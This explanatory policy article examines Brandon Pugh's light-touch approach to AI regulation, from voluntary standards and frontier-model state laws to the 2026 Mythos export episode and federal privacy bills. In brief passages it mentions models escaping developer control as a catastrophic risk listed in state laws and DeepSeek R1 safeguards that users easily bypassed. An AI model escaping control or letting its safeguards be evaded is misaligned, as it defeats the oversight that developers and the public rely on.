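# Brandon Pugh's light-touch approach to AI regulation and its critics

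## Who Brandon Pugh is and what light-touch regulation means

Brandon Pugh is an American lawyer and cybersecurity specialist who has been principal cyber advisor to the Secretary of the Army since June 2025. For nearly three and a half years before that, he directed cybersecurity and emerging-threats policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, D.C. In commentary, testimony and filings from that period, he argued that the United States should govern artificial intelligence (AI) through voluntary security standards, a national privacy law and rules aimed at specific risks. He opposed licensing and other broad controls on developers. Policymakers often call this approach light-touch regulation. Its supporters think heavier rules would slow useful technology, including tools that defend computer networks, and help China catch up. Its critics doubt that companies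 will restrain themselves when doing so costs money, and say some harms from AI may be too large to repair afterward.

### From the New Jersey legislature to the Army

Pugh studied law at Rutgers, and his early work was in emergency management, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. He later became legislative counsel to the minority office of the New Jersey General Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature. According to *Brandon Pugh*, his biography at the R Street Institute think tank, he handled nearly all of the office's policy and legislation on cybersecurity, emerging technology and privacy, and advised a caucus of 28 members.

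Pugh was already a senior fellow at R Street when it made him director of its Cybersecurity and Emerging Threats team in January 2022. The announcement, R Street Institute's *R Street welcomes Brandon Pugh as new director* (2022), listed the subjects he would lead on, including data privacy, emerging national security threats and diversity in the cybersecurity workforce. AI was not on the list, which was published almost eleven months before ChatGPT was released. Pugh came to AI through security and privacy, and his recommendations still focus on them. They cover attacks on AI systems, stolen data and the use of AI in defense at length, but contain very little on discrimination by algorithms or on models that act against their developers' wishes.

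President Trump named Pugh the Army's principal cyber advisor on June 16, 2025. He was the third person appointed to the post, according to the U.S. Army's *Army’s new cyber advisor sets tone for priorities*. His predecessor, Michael Sulmeyer, had left to become the Defense Department's first cyber policy chief, MeriTalk reported in *Army Names Brandon Pugh Principal Cyber Advisor*. Congress created the Army position in 2020. Its holder advises the Secretary and the Army Chief of Staff on all cyber matters and certifies the Army's cyber budget, according to the U.S. Army. The Army still listed Pugh in the job in December 2026.

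Since then, his public remarks on AI have been about how the Army should buy and use it. Two months into the job, he asked a conference in Augusta, Georgia, how the Army could “push AI to the warfighter”, according to AFCEA's *Warfighters Need AI Combined With Cyber*. A year later, in Breaking Defense's *Army cyber defenses need ‘dedicated funding’ for AI, top official says*, he argued for a separate budget for AI in cyber defense. One of the efforts he is pressing, Project Griffin, would use AI to find threats on the Army's networks and respond to them automatically. These remarks do not address what the law should require of companies that build AI, so they do not show whether his views on that have changed since he left R Street.

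### R Street, its funders and its two AI teams

Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market group, founded R Street on June 1, 2012. Its *About R Street* page describes its mission as support for “free markets and limited, effective government” and states that it accepts no government funding. The organization links to its tax filings and audited accounts but does not name its donors on that page, and US tax law does not require this kind of charity to name them publicly.

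Some of R Street's donors publish their grants. The Hewlett Foundation awarded $1 million to R Street's cyber program eleven months before Pugh took charge of the team (Hewlett Foundation, *R Street Institute*, 2021). It later added $400,000 for the same program (Hewlett Foundation, 2022) and gave $1.25 million toward the institute's general costs (Hewlett Foundation, 2024). The foundation wrote of one of its cyber grants that it hoped for “a center-right institution for American cyber policy”, so the program's political leaning was part of what it meant to fund.

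R Street also appears in Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, a 2025 list of the politically engaged groups that receive the most money from the company's US policy team. Google develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so it has a stake in how strictly the government regulates them. The list gives no amounts, and it also includes the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Knowledge, which often want stricter rules for technology companies than R Street does. The payments are a reason to check R Street's arguments carefully, but they do not show that Google shaped those arguments, and nothing in the list connects the money to Pugh's team. R Street concedes in its *Impact Report 2025* that “no research organization is entirely free from outside influence”, and points to its internal rules on research agendas, hiring and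 fundraising.

Two teams at R Street worked on AI, and the division between them is clearest in March 2025. That month, R Street answered the White House's request for public comments on its planned AI Action Plan, a statement of federal priorities for the technology, with two filings dated the same day. Pugh and Haiman Wong, a fellow on his team, signed the one on cybersecurity and privacy (R Street Institute, 2025). Their colleague Adam Thierer wrote the other, on AI governance in general, including whether federal law should displace state AI laws. Each filing refers readers to the other for the topics it does not cover. R Street also credits its technology and innovation program, not Pugh's team, with the idea of a moratorium, a fixed period in which states may not enforce AI-specific laws. Pugh and Thierer agreed on much, but Thierer's arguments are not evidence of Pugh's views.

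Thierer used the phrase "light-touch" in a heading. Pugh did not use it in any of the four documents that present his case, where he preferred words like "balanced", "risk-based" and "even-handed". Almost nobody in the debate would reject those words, so they do little to distinguish one policy from another. Looking at the tools a government can choose from helps show the differences.

### The main instruments of regulation

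A voluntary standard is published guidance that organizations may follow but are not legally required to. In the United States, the main source of such guidance for AI is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes voluntary frameworks for cybersecurity, privacy and AI risk.

A reporting duty requires someone to tell the government something but otherwise leaves them free to carry on. For example, a doctor who diagnoses measles must notify the health department but needs no one's permission to treat the patient. The value of a reporting duty depends on what officials do with the information and whether they can keep it safe.

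An audit is a check by an outsider, such as the independent accountant who examines a publicly traded company's books each year and gives an opinion on whether they are accurate. Auditors need standards to measure against, which is one reason standards matter even to people who find voluntary ones too weak.

Licensing is stricter and comes earlier. A developer must have government approval before building or releasing a product. This lets the government stop a dangerous product before it hurts anyone, but it can also delay a safe one. Large companies can usually afford to apply more easily than small ones.

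Liability, by contrast, applies after harm occurs. A shop may mop its floor however it likes, but a customer who slips on a wet patch can sue, and the prospect of paying gives the owner a reason to put out a sign. Liability works well when the injury is visible, the victim can show who caused it, and the responsible company can afford to pay. Much of the argument about advanced AI is over how often those conditions would hold.

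In practice, governments combine these tools. Drivers need a license and are also liable for crashes they cause. A court may take a company's failure to follow a voluntary standard as evidence of carelessness.

Light-touch regulation relies on voluntary standards, existing law and narrow rules, and avoids requiring companies to get permission before releasing a product. Existing law includes liability and technology-neutral laws, such as those against fraud or discrimination, which apply whatever tool the wrongdoer used. Of the five instruments, a light-touch regulator tries voluntary standards and liability first and rejects licensing. People who would accept the light-touch label disagree about the other two, reporting duties and audits.

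### The 2023 executive order and Pugh's four documents

The first large federal test of these distinctions was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies but is not a statute, and a later president can cancel it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), began from the premise that AI holds “extraordinary potential for both promise and peril” and aimed to secure the benefits by managing the risks across the whole government. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counted more than 100 provisions under eight principles, including safety and security, innovation, workers, civil rights and consumer protection.

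The order's main requirement for developers of the most powerful models was to report to the Commerce Department. Pugh and his colleague Amy Chang explained in R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the White House’s AI Executive Order* that companies whose models could pose a serious risk to security or public health would have to report how they were protecting those models from malicious actors. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president authority over industry in emergencies. Companies did not have to wait for approval after filing a report, so the requirement was not a form of licensing.

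President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order. In a podcast that week for the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier, Gavoor and Patja (2025) presented these first moves as a pivot toward “relentless innovation”.

Pugh's case spans both administrations, in four documents:

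- In the October 2023 commentary, Pugh and Chang welcome the order's support for NIST standards and warn agencies against overreach in carrying it out.
- Pugh (2024), in *Submitted Statement of Brandon Pugh*, asks a bipartisan House task force on AI for a national privacy law that leaves AI-specific measures to be dealt with separately.
- In R Street Institute's *Key Cybersecurity and AI Policy Priorities for Trump’s Second Administration* (2025), an explainer from January of that year, Pugh and Wong ask the government to define how much risk is acceptable and to develop guidance industry by industry.
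- In the March 2025 comments to the White House, Pugh and Wong repeat much of that program and add recommendations on open-source AI, meaning models whose code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public.

*Key Data Privacy and Security Priorities for 2025*, a second explainer from January 2025 by Pugh and Ward, is about privacy but is easy to confuse with the one on AI.

Pugh wrote the House statement alone and signed the other three with colleagues. He wrote all four as a representative of R Street, so they are better evidence of the positions he was willing to defend in public than of his private opinions. Their tone toward Biden's order hardened over time. In 2023 Pugh and Chang worried about its short deadlines and feared that agencies would read it as a “blank check”, but they found a fair amount to praise. In the R Street Institute comments of March 2025, Pugh and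 Wong told the new administration that the order had “imposed heavy-handed regulations on private-sector AI advancement”. They did not say which provisions they meant, and they misdated the order to 2021.

The four documents fit the definition of light-touch regulation, though not perfectly. They mention licensing by name only once, where Pugh and Wong propose a cybersecurity checklist for open-source AI as an alternative. Pugh had more questions than objections about reporting duties. He and Chang asked which developers must report, what the penalties would be and who would see the information. He did not oppose audits either, and in the January 2025 explainer from the R Street Institute, he and Wong want NIST to develop security metrics as a foundation for “consistent audits across sectors”.

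Pugh's position on liability fits the usual case for light-touch regulation least well. In the March 2025 comments, he and Wong suggest legal shields for developers of lower-risk open-source models when someone else misuses them. A reasonable argument for this is that a volunteer who publishes an educational tool can hardly police every user. But defenders of a light touch usually argue that the courts will deal with harm after it happens, and a shielded developer has less to fear from the courts. The wider Congress made the shield, the more the approach would rely on voluntary standards alone.

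Pugh did want the government to act in some areas. R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity* shows that a binding national privacy law was his team's leading cause, and he thought the law should include data-security requirements. He and Wong were open to restrictions on foreign models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. After Biden's order came out, Pugh said he hoped the White House would keep pressing Congress to act, according to R Street Institute's *AI Order Puts Agencies Front and Center in Building Safeguards*.

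General searches on Pugh's name found no published critic who responds to him directly, but the searches were not exhaustive, so one may exist. AI safety and consumer-protection advocates have instead argued against the position he shares with many others. Objections to Thierer, or to R Street as a whole, apply to Pugh only where he has said the same thing.

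## Voluntary security standards in place of licensing

Pugh's case for voluntary standards starts from computer security. He thought AI was already helping the people who defend networks, and he feared that rules meant to make AI safe would deprive them of some AI tools. He made this case most fully in the March 2025 R Street Institute comments that he and Wong sent to the White House.

### The argument step by step

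Pugh and Wong began with the benefits for defenders, writing that AI can cut the analysis of a security incident from minutes to milliseconds and detect new threats. They acknowledged that attackers benefit too. Criminal groups and state-backed hackers from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used generative AI to translate papers, look up intelligence agencies and get help with code.

Pugh and Wong think broad rules could hurt defenders. Security teams have for years used machine learning to work out what normal traffic on a network looks like and raise an alarm when something unusual happens. A rule restricting "AI in critical infrastructure" could cover this kind of anomaly detection along with the newer systems that worried the rule's drafters, and a power company might become less secure by complying. In their January 2025 R Street Institute explainer, Pugh and Wong wrote that some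 proposals had already made this mistake, but they did not name one.

They also argued that adversaries will keep misusing AI whatever the United States restricts at home. That is plainly true of a foreign group running its own model. It is less true of one that uses an American company's service, because a rule can require the company to watch for abuse by its foreign users. Such a rule may become less effective over time. In a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren noted that researchers had already reproduced some of the most advanced hacking abilities with models anyone can download.

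AI systems pose different risks in different industries. One that manages a substation on the power grid could cause a blackout, while one that analyzes medical records could fail in other ways. Pugh and Wong therefore wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks, to write separate guidance for each sector with the agencies that know it, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These differences are a good reason to tailor rules, but they do not show that the rules should be voluntary, since the FDA itself requires approval for many medical devices.

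Pugh relied on NIST for voluntary security standards. In the October 2023 R Street Institute commentary, he and Chang called the agency a proven leader in this kind of work. NIST can revise guidance as the technology changes, usually faster than Congress can amend a law.

Pugh and Wong concluded that the government should offer guidance on risk tolerance, frameworks for each sector and security checklists. Risk tolerance is the level of risk an organization decides in advance to accept in return for a benefit. In January 2025 they wanted NIST to set parameters for federal bodies. By March they also wanted the guidance to help private companies, including in deciding where a human should stay in charge. They did not explain who should set the level when the harm would fall on outsiders. A bank that tolerates some fraud bears much of the loss itself, but a developer whose model helps someone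 attack a water system may suffer little of the harm. Voluntary guidance leaves the developer free to accept that risk to others.

Instead of licensing or certification, they proposed a checklist for open-source AI that could cover tests before release, openness about where a model came from, and extra safeguards for uses such as critical infrastructure. They generally disliked top-down regulation, which suggests that they would have opposed licensing for other models too.

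### Where Pugh accepted firmer rules

Pugh was more willing to accept binding rules for cybersecurity in general than for AI. In *An opportunity for Trump’s deregulation journey*, a CyberScoop opinion article from the weeks after the 2024 election, he described companies that answer to several regulators and face overlapping or contradictory security rules, so their security staff put compliance ahead of security. He wrote that Congress had passed a law to make cyberattack reporting uniform, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission issued its own reporting rules soon afterward.

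Pugh proposed harmonization, which could mean one set of baseline requirements across agencies, with some regulators free to add rules for their own sectors, or reciprocity, where complying with one framework counts as complying with another. He accepted that the common requirements might be binding, since they would still streamline and reduce the existing ones. He was comfortable requiring practices that most companies already follow or should follow, but wary of requiring expensive ones that many do not need. He admitted that deciding which practices belong in the baseline would be the hardest part. In the R Street Institute's January explainer, he and Wong suggested that Congress let a body such as the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director establish and test baseline rules.

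The same reasoning could support a short list of binding security requirements for frontier developers, such as protecting model weights from theft, but Pugh did not propose one.

Security failures also explain why he and Wong were open to restrictions on foreign models. In the March comments to the White House, the R Street Institute team cited DeepSeek's R1 model, which had leaked chat histories and had safeguards that users could easily bypass. But in the same filing, Pugh and Wong opposed blanket bans and approved of Microsoft's decision to run R1 on isolated servers with strict access controls. The two positions are compatible if the restrictions would apply to DeepSeek's own online service and not to isolated copies, but Pugh and Wong did not specify which restrictions they would support.

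### Biden's order in 2023 and in 2025

Pugh's treatment of Executive Order 14110 shows how his emphasis shifted. In their 2023 commentary for the R Street Institute, he and Chang raised practical concerns. For example, the order required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks, and Pugh and Chang asked how the government would define such a case. They also hoped the United States would stay in the global discussion of AI.

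In the 2025 comments from the R Street Institute, by contrast, Pugh and Wong put AI "safety" in quotation marks and wanted the government to counter foreign safety measures that might hold back innovation. They now called the order heavy-handed, although it had required reports from developers, not licenses. The administration they were writing to had revoked the order less than two months earlier, which may explain some of the harsher language.

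Pugh's recommendations changed less than his tone between 2023 and 2025. Biden's executive order directed NIST to develop standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Pugh and Chang welcomed that directive in 2023, and Pugh and Wong asked for standard guidance on red-teaming in 2025.

### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on frontier models after Pugh left R Street. These laws are a useful test of his worry that AI rules will cover too much.

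All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They focus on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

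The first of these laws, *California SB 53* (2025; AGORA's copy), requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Each company chooses most of its framework's content, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. The legislature explained that many developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail.

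New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of this and take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describe the main differences:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
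| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ownership and contact statement | No | Every two years | Every year, with a fee |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

These laws would not apply to Pugh's anomaly detector, a specialized tool that takes far less computing power to train than the threshold. If a security company builds a product on someone else's frontier model, the main duties fall on the developer that trained the model.

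Illinois comes closest to licensing. From January 2027, a large developer may not build, release or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But this is closer to business registration than to drug approval. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and Morrison Foerster does not describe any power for the state to refuse a statement because a model looks dangerous.

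The laws may come to cover more models. Only a handful exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The revenue test would still spare small companies the heaviest duties, and California must review its definitions every year. Even some supporters of stricter rules dislike such thresholds. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) called the computing thresholds in earlier European and federal rules arbitrary because they do not measure actual risk.

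Pugh's complaint about duplication fits the three state laws better than his complaint about breadth. A developer could have to report one serious incident to three states under two different deadlines. Still, all three laws let officials accept compliance with equivalent federal rules in place of some state duties, an approach close to the reciprocity Pugh proposed for cybersecurity. Crowell & Moring also advises clients that a single compliance program can cover the core duties in all three states.

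### Did companies keep their voluntary promises?

Pugh's own example allows a partial check of whether voluntary standards work. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report publicly on what their systems could do. Pugh and Chang wrote in an R Street Institute commentary that this approach "appropriately leveraged the expertise" of those closest to the technology.

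Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept these promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored each company on every indicator, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

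The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple, which joined a year after the first signatories, scored 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes most of the leading American developers, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the commitment closest to Pugh's concerns. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their results. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which they list among 11 companies with a score of zero but give full marks in their detailed table.

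A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, a careful company may keep its security arrangements secret, and some signatories had few models to protect. The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because it does not measure what the companies were doing beforehand. It does show that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its promises. Wang and colleagues recommended more precise commitments and regular public reports, neither of which would require licensing.

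### Whether voluntary standards need a threat behind them

Some critics think companies follow voluntary standards mainly to avoid regulation. David Beier, a former domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore, argued in The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* that such standards work only when companies face a credible threat of regulation. He cited the 2008 financial crisis as an example of failed self-regulation, though the comparison is loose because banks had many regulators at the time.

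The history of NIST's cybersecurity framework is better evidence, and it supports both sides. Liu (2026) traced the framework's spread in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*. NIST published it in 2014, and federal inspectors began organizing their yearly security audits around it in 2016. The next year, President Trump ordered agencies to use it, and agencies that did badly risked trouble with their technology budgets. It then spread to businesses through government contracts, and states including Ohio and Utah gave companies that followed it a defense in lawsuits over data breaches.

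Pugh can fairly point to this cybersecurity standard as a voluntary one that became widely used without a law requiring every company to adopt it. But the government made it mandatory for its own agencies and gave businesses reasons to adopt it. Liu contrasts it with President Obama's 2012 privacy principles for consumers. The White House had no similar leverage over most technology companies, and no member of Congress sponsored its proposal to turn the principles into law. Liu thinks AI looks more like cybersecurity because the government is a major customer.

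Defenders of voluntary standards reply that the system already works. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued this in a 2026 Washington Examiner piece, *If the administration panics at every AI advance*. He pointed to NIST's guidance and to agreements under which most frontier developers let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. He added that early regulators could not have foreseen online commerce, and that strict rules for the internet might have prevented it.

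The testing agreements do exist, and they cover the companies that matter most. But Londono was writing in May 2026, while some officials were openly considering a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Ferren expected developers to join the government's next voluntary program partly to prevent stricter rules. If he is right, voluntary standards may depend on the threat of stricter rules, which their defenders want to remove.

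### The trial of 2026

That next program was a response to alarm over a single model, Claude Mythos. When Anthropic announced it in April 2026, the company said it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected partners. The White House drafted an order asking developers to let the government examine such models 90 days before release. It withdrew the draft after technology executives objected and cut the period to 30 days, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

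President Trump signed the final version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing those models to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws with the industry's help, and directs officials to expand the use of AI in defending government networks, much as Pugh had recommended.

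CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because the main developers already had testing agreements with the government. Rocco reported in *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors stronger AI rules, welcomed the order and asked Congress to make its protections mandatory.

Ten days later, on June 12, the government imposed a licensing requirement anyway. The Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government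 had not published the order, and a senior Commerce official later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed it, S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the requirement at the end of the month, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

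Someone who shares Pugh's view can take this as a warning about licensing. Officials cut off a widely available product without giving public reasons, and customers lost access while the company negotiated. Beier and MacCarthy also thought the action was arbitrary, but they want Congress to create a licensing system with independent audits, published standards and automatic approval if the government misses a deadline, so that officials have less room to improvise. The episode provides little evidence of whether voluntary review works, because the export controls came in June and agencies had until August to design the program.

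## A national privacy law in place of AI-specific rules

Pugh wanted AI security standards to be voluntary but wanted Congress to pass a binding privacy law, mainly because AI depends on data. In his June 2024 statement to the House AI task force, he wrote that the growing use of AI made such a law more timely than ever. Federal rules covered some kinds of information, such as medical records, but the country had no general privacy law. Fewer than twenty states had passed their own, so most Americans had no general right to learn how companies used their data.

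Pugh also wanted a privacy law for national security reasons. In the March 2025 R Street Institute comments, he and Wong warned that China wanted to steal Americans' data and could use AI to infer sensitive facts from it, such as who might be an intelligence asset. Restricting American AI developers would do little about that, but requiring companies to guard the data they hold might help.

A privacy law applies to personal information no matter what tool a company uses, so lawmakers do not have to define AI or predict what it will do. But because it covers only personal information, it cannot deal with every danger from AI. If a model helps someone hack a water system, the harm does not depend on anyone's personal data. Pugh did not claim that a privacy law would cover such cases.

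### Pugh's conditions for a federal law

Pugh told the task force that any federal privacy law must do five things:

- Focus on privacy and leave AI-specific measures to other legislation.
- Leave room for innovation, including uses of data that nobody has thought of yet.
- Protect consumers' rights and show people how companies collect, use and transfer their data. Pugh remarked that most people accept privacy notices without reading or understanding them.
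- Be workable for businesses of every type and size, since many companies doing good AI research are small.
- Preempt state and local privacy and data-security laws, so that one national standard replaces them.

He and Wong added detail in the R Street Institute's March 2025 comments. They wanted the law to include data-security requirements, because existing ones covered only certain sectors, and enforcement that nobody could abuse. They recommended Texas and other states as models and rejected the European Union's "overreaching efforts", but did not specify which Texas rules they liked or which European ones they disliked.

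Pugh and Wong also opposed "rigid data-minimization rules", which limit how much personal data a company may collect or use based on a stated purpose or need. They feared that a strict limit would keep AI developers from getting the data they needed.

Instead, they wanted the government to encourage privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organizations learn from data while revealing less about the people in it. They proposed grants, research funding and possibly legal protection for companies that adopt these tools in good faith. One such tool, differential privacy, adds random noise to data or results. In a simple version, a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever missed a loan payment. Each person flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. About 500 people will answer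 at random, and about 250 of them will say yes. If 400 people say yes overall, roughly 150 of the 500 truthful answers were yes, so about 30 percent of the group has missed a payment. But nobody can tell whether a particular person's "yes" was true. The noise makes the estimate less accurate, especially for small groups.

### One app under two data-minimization rules

The kind of data minimization a law requires matters a great deal. Suppose the company behind a recipe app wants its users' grocery purchase histories to train an AI model that predicts what people will buy. The app can show recipes without this data, but the company's privacy notice discloses that it uses customer data to train AI.

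One kind of privacy rule lets a company collect whatever is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed. If an app company discloses AI training as a purpose, it can probably collect purchase histories to train a model that predicts purchases, because the model plausibly needs them. A user who objects may have little choice except to stop using the app.

Another kind of rule lets a company collect only the data it needs to provide the service the user requested. If the user asked for recipes, the company cannot collect their purchase history, even if it clearly discloses its plans. If the user later signs up for a feature that plans meals around past purchases, the company can collect the history for that feature, but it would still have trouble justifying its use in an unrelated model.

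Caitriona Fitzgerald is deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for stronger privacy laws. In *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, she pointed to Maryland's service-based rule, which limits data collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for a product or service the consumer requested. Maryland has a stricter test for sensitive data.

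Such a rule has drawbacks. Kirk Nahra, a privacy lawyer, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that data minimization and AI are "fundamentally inconsistent". He thought some sensitive data could be useful for training if companies protected it properly. For instance, a company might need to know its customers' ages to check whether its model works as well for older people. Lawmakers could write exceptions for uses like this. Pugh and Wong objected only to "rigid" rules, so they might have accepted a service-based rule with enough exceptions, but they did not describe one.

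### The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024

When Pugh addressed the task force, Congress was considering the American Privacy Rights Act. Its sponsors were the Democratic chair of the Senate commerce committee and the Republican chair of the House commerce committee. Pugh did not name the bill in his statement, but its discussion draft contained the kind of AI provisions he wanted to keep separate.

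According to the IAPP, the draft would have let people opt out of algorithms that made or helped make consequential decisions about them. Large data holders would have had to assess the effects of such algorithms, describe the training data and explain how they were preventing bias. Developers would have had to evaluate the design of an algorithm before releasing it. The draft would also have prohibited companies from using personal data in ways that discriminated by race, sex, disability and other characteristics.

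The draft defined algorithms broadly enough to include ordinary statistical methods, so a bank that ranked customers with a simple formula might have had to follow the same rules as one that used advanced AI. This supports Pugh's worry about breadth. But Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, thought a privacy law with data minimization and checks on algorithms should be the "bedrock" of AI regulation. Keeping privacy and AI regulation separate, as Pugh wanted, would leave those checks to a later bill that Congress might never pass.

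The bill failed anyway. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer interviewed in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), said some past efforts had lost support because lawmakers from California and other states did not want to give up their own privacy laws. Preemption of state laws, which Pugh considered essential, was therefore also one of the main obstacles to the law he wanted.

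### The SECURE Data Act of 2026

House Republicans introduced a new bill on April 21, 2026, ten months after Pugh joined the Army. There is no sign that he wrote or endorsed it. But the text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), resembles his proposals in many respects:

| What Pugh proposed | What the bill contains |
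|---|---|
| A focus on privacy | No mention of AI, but a right to opt out of fully automated decisions that deny someone health care, rental housing or a job |
| Room for innovation | Collection for any disclosed purpose, and an exemption for internal product research |
| Rights and transparency | Rights to see, correct, delete and transfer data, and to opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising; a required privacy notice |
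| Workable compliance | Size thresholds, voluntary codes of conduct for smaller businesses, and 45 days to fix a violation |
| Preemption | Displacement of any state law that "relates to" the bill's provisions |
| Data security | A duty to maintain reasonable security practices |
| Incentives for privacy-enhancing technologies | None by name, but lighter duties for data that companies have separated from people's identities |

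The bill is closest to Pugh's position on preemption and leaving out AI. Its one provision on automated decisions is narrow because a company can avoid it by involving a human in the decision. On security, companies can gain a presumption that they complied, partly by running a program based on a recognized federal or international framework. NIST's cybersecurity framework would be an obvious candidate.

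The bill leaves room for innovation beyond what its rule on disclosed purposes allows. It does not restrict companies from using personal data for internal research to "develop, improve, or repair" a product or technology. The recipe company could argue that training its model counts as internal research, so the minimization rule might not limit the training. The bill does not define internal research, so courts would have to decide. Its definition of personal data also excludes most information people have made public, such as unrestricted social media posts. Developers could therefore continue to train models on much of the public web without meeting the bill's requirements.

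On compliance, the bill goes further than Pugh's condition by exempting many businesses entirely. It covers a company that handles the data of more than 200,000 people a year and has at least $25 million in revenue, or one that handles the data of 100,000 people and makes at least a quarter of its revenue from selling it. An AI startup with five million users, $10 million in revenue and no data sales would be exempt. States might be unable to fill that gap, because a court could decide that a state privacy law covering the startup "relates to" the federal one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* explains that the bill also exempts whole financial and health organizations, while newer state laws tend to exempt only the data that other federal laws already protect. Pugh had complained that the state patchwork left gaps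 in Americans' protection.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and no committee vote had been reported. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists 11 sponsors, all Republicans, and no formal action after the bill went to committee in April. A subcommittee held a hearing on June 3. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive privacy law passing by year's end was "vanishingly small". The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

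### Objections from consumer advocates

Fitzgerald's testimony at the June hearing was about the bill, not Pugh, but many of her objections also apply to his proposals. She argued that tying data collection to disclosed purposes preserves "notice and choice", a system in which companies describe what they do and consumers either accept it or go without the service. Her eight-year-old son's soccer leagues require parents to download apps to see the schedule, and a parent who rejects an app's terms cannot use it. Fitzgerald also pointed out that the rule encourages companies to list as many purposes as they can.

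*Is America Finally Getting a National Data Privacy Law* (2026), from the law firm K&L Gates, takes a more favorable view of the same provision and predicts that it would curb excessive collection and unexpected uses of data. But Connecticut already has a similar rule, and its attorney general called it an "exploitable standard" and recommended switching to Maryland's approach. The attorney general's experience enforcing the rule is better evidence than a prediction. Pugh's own remark that few people read privacy notices also counts against a rule that relies on them.

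Fitzgerald was also concerned about enforcement. Only the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce the bill, so people could not sue a company that ignored their deletion requests. Officials would have to give a company 45 days to fix a violation before taking action. A company that had secretly sold people's locations could avoid a penalty by stopping within that time, even though the buyers would already have the data.

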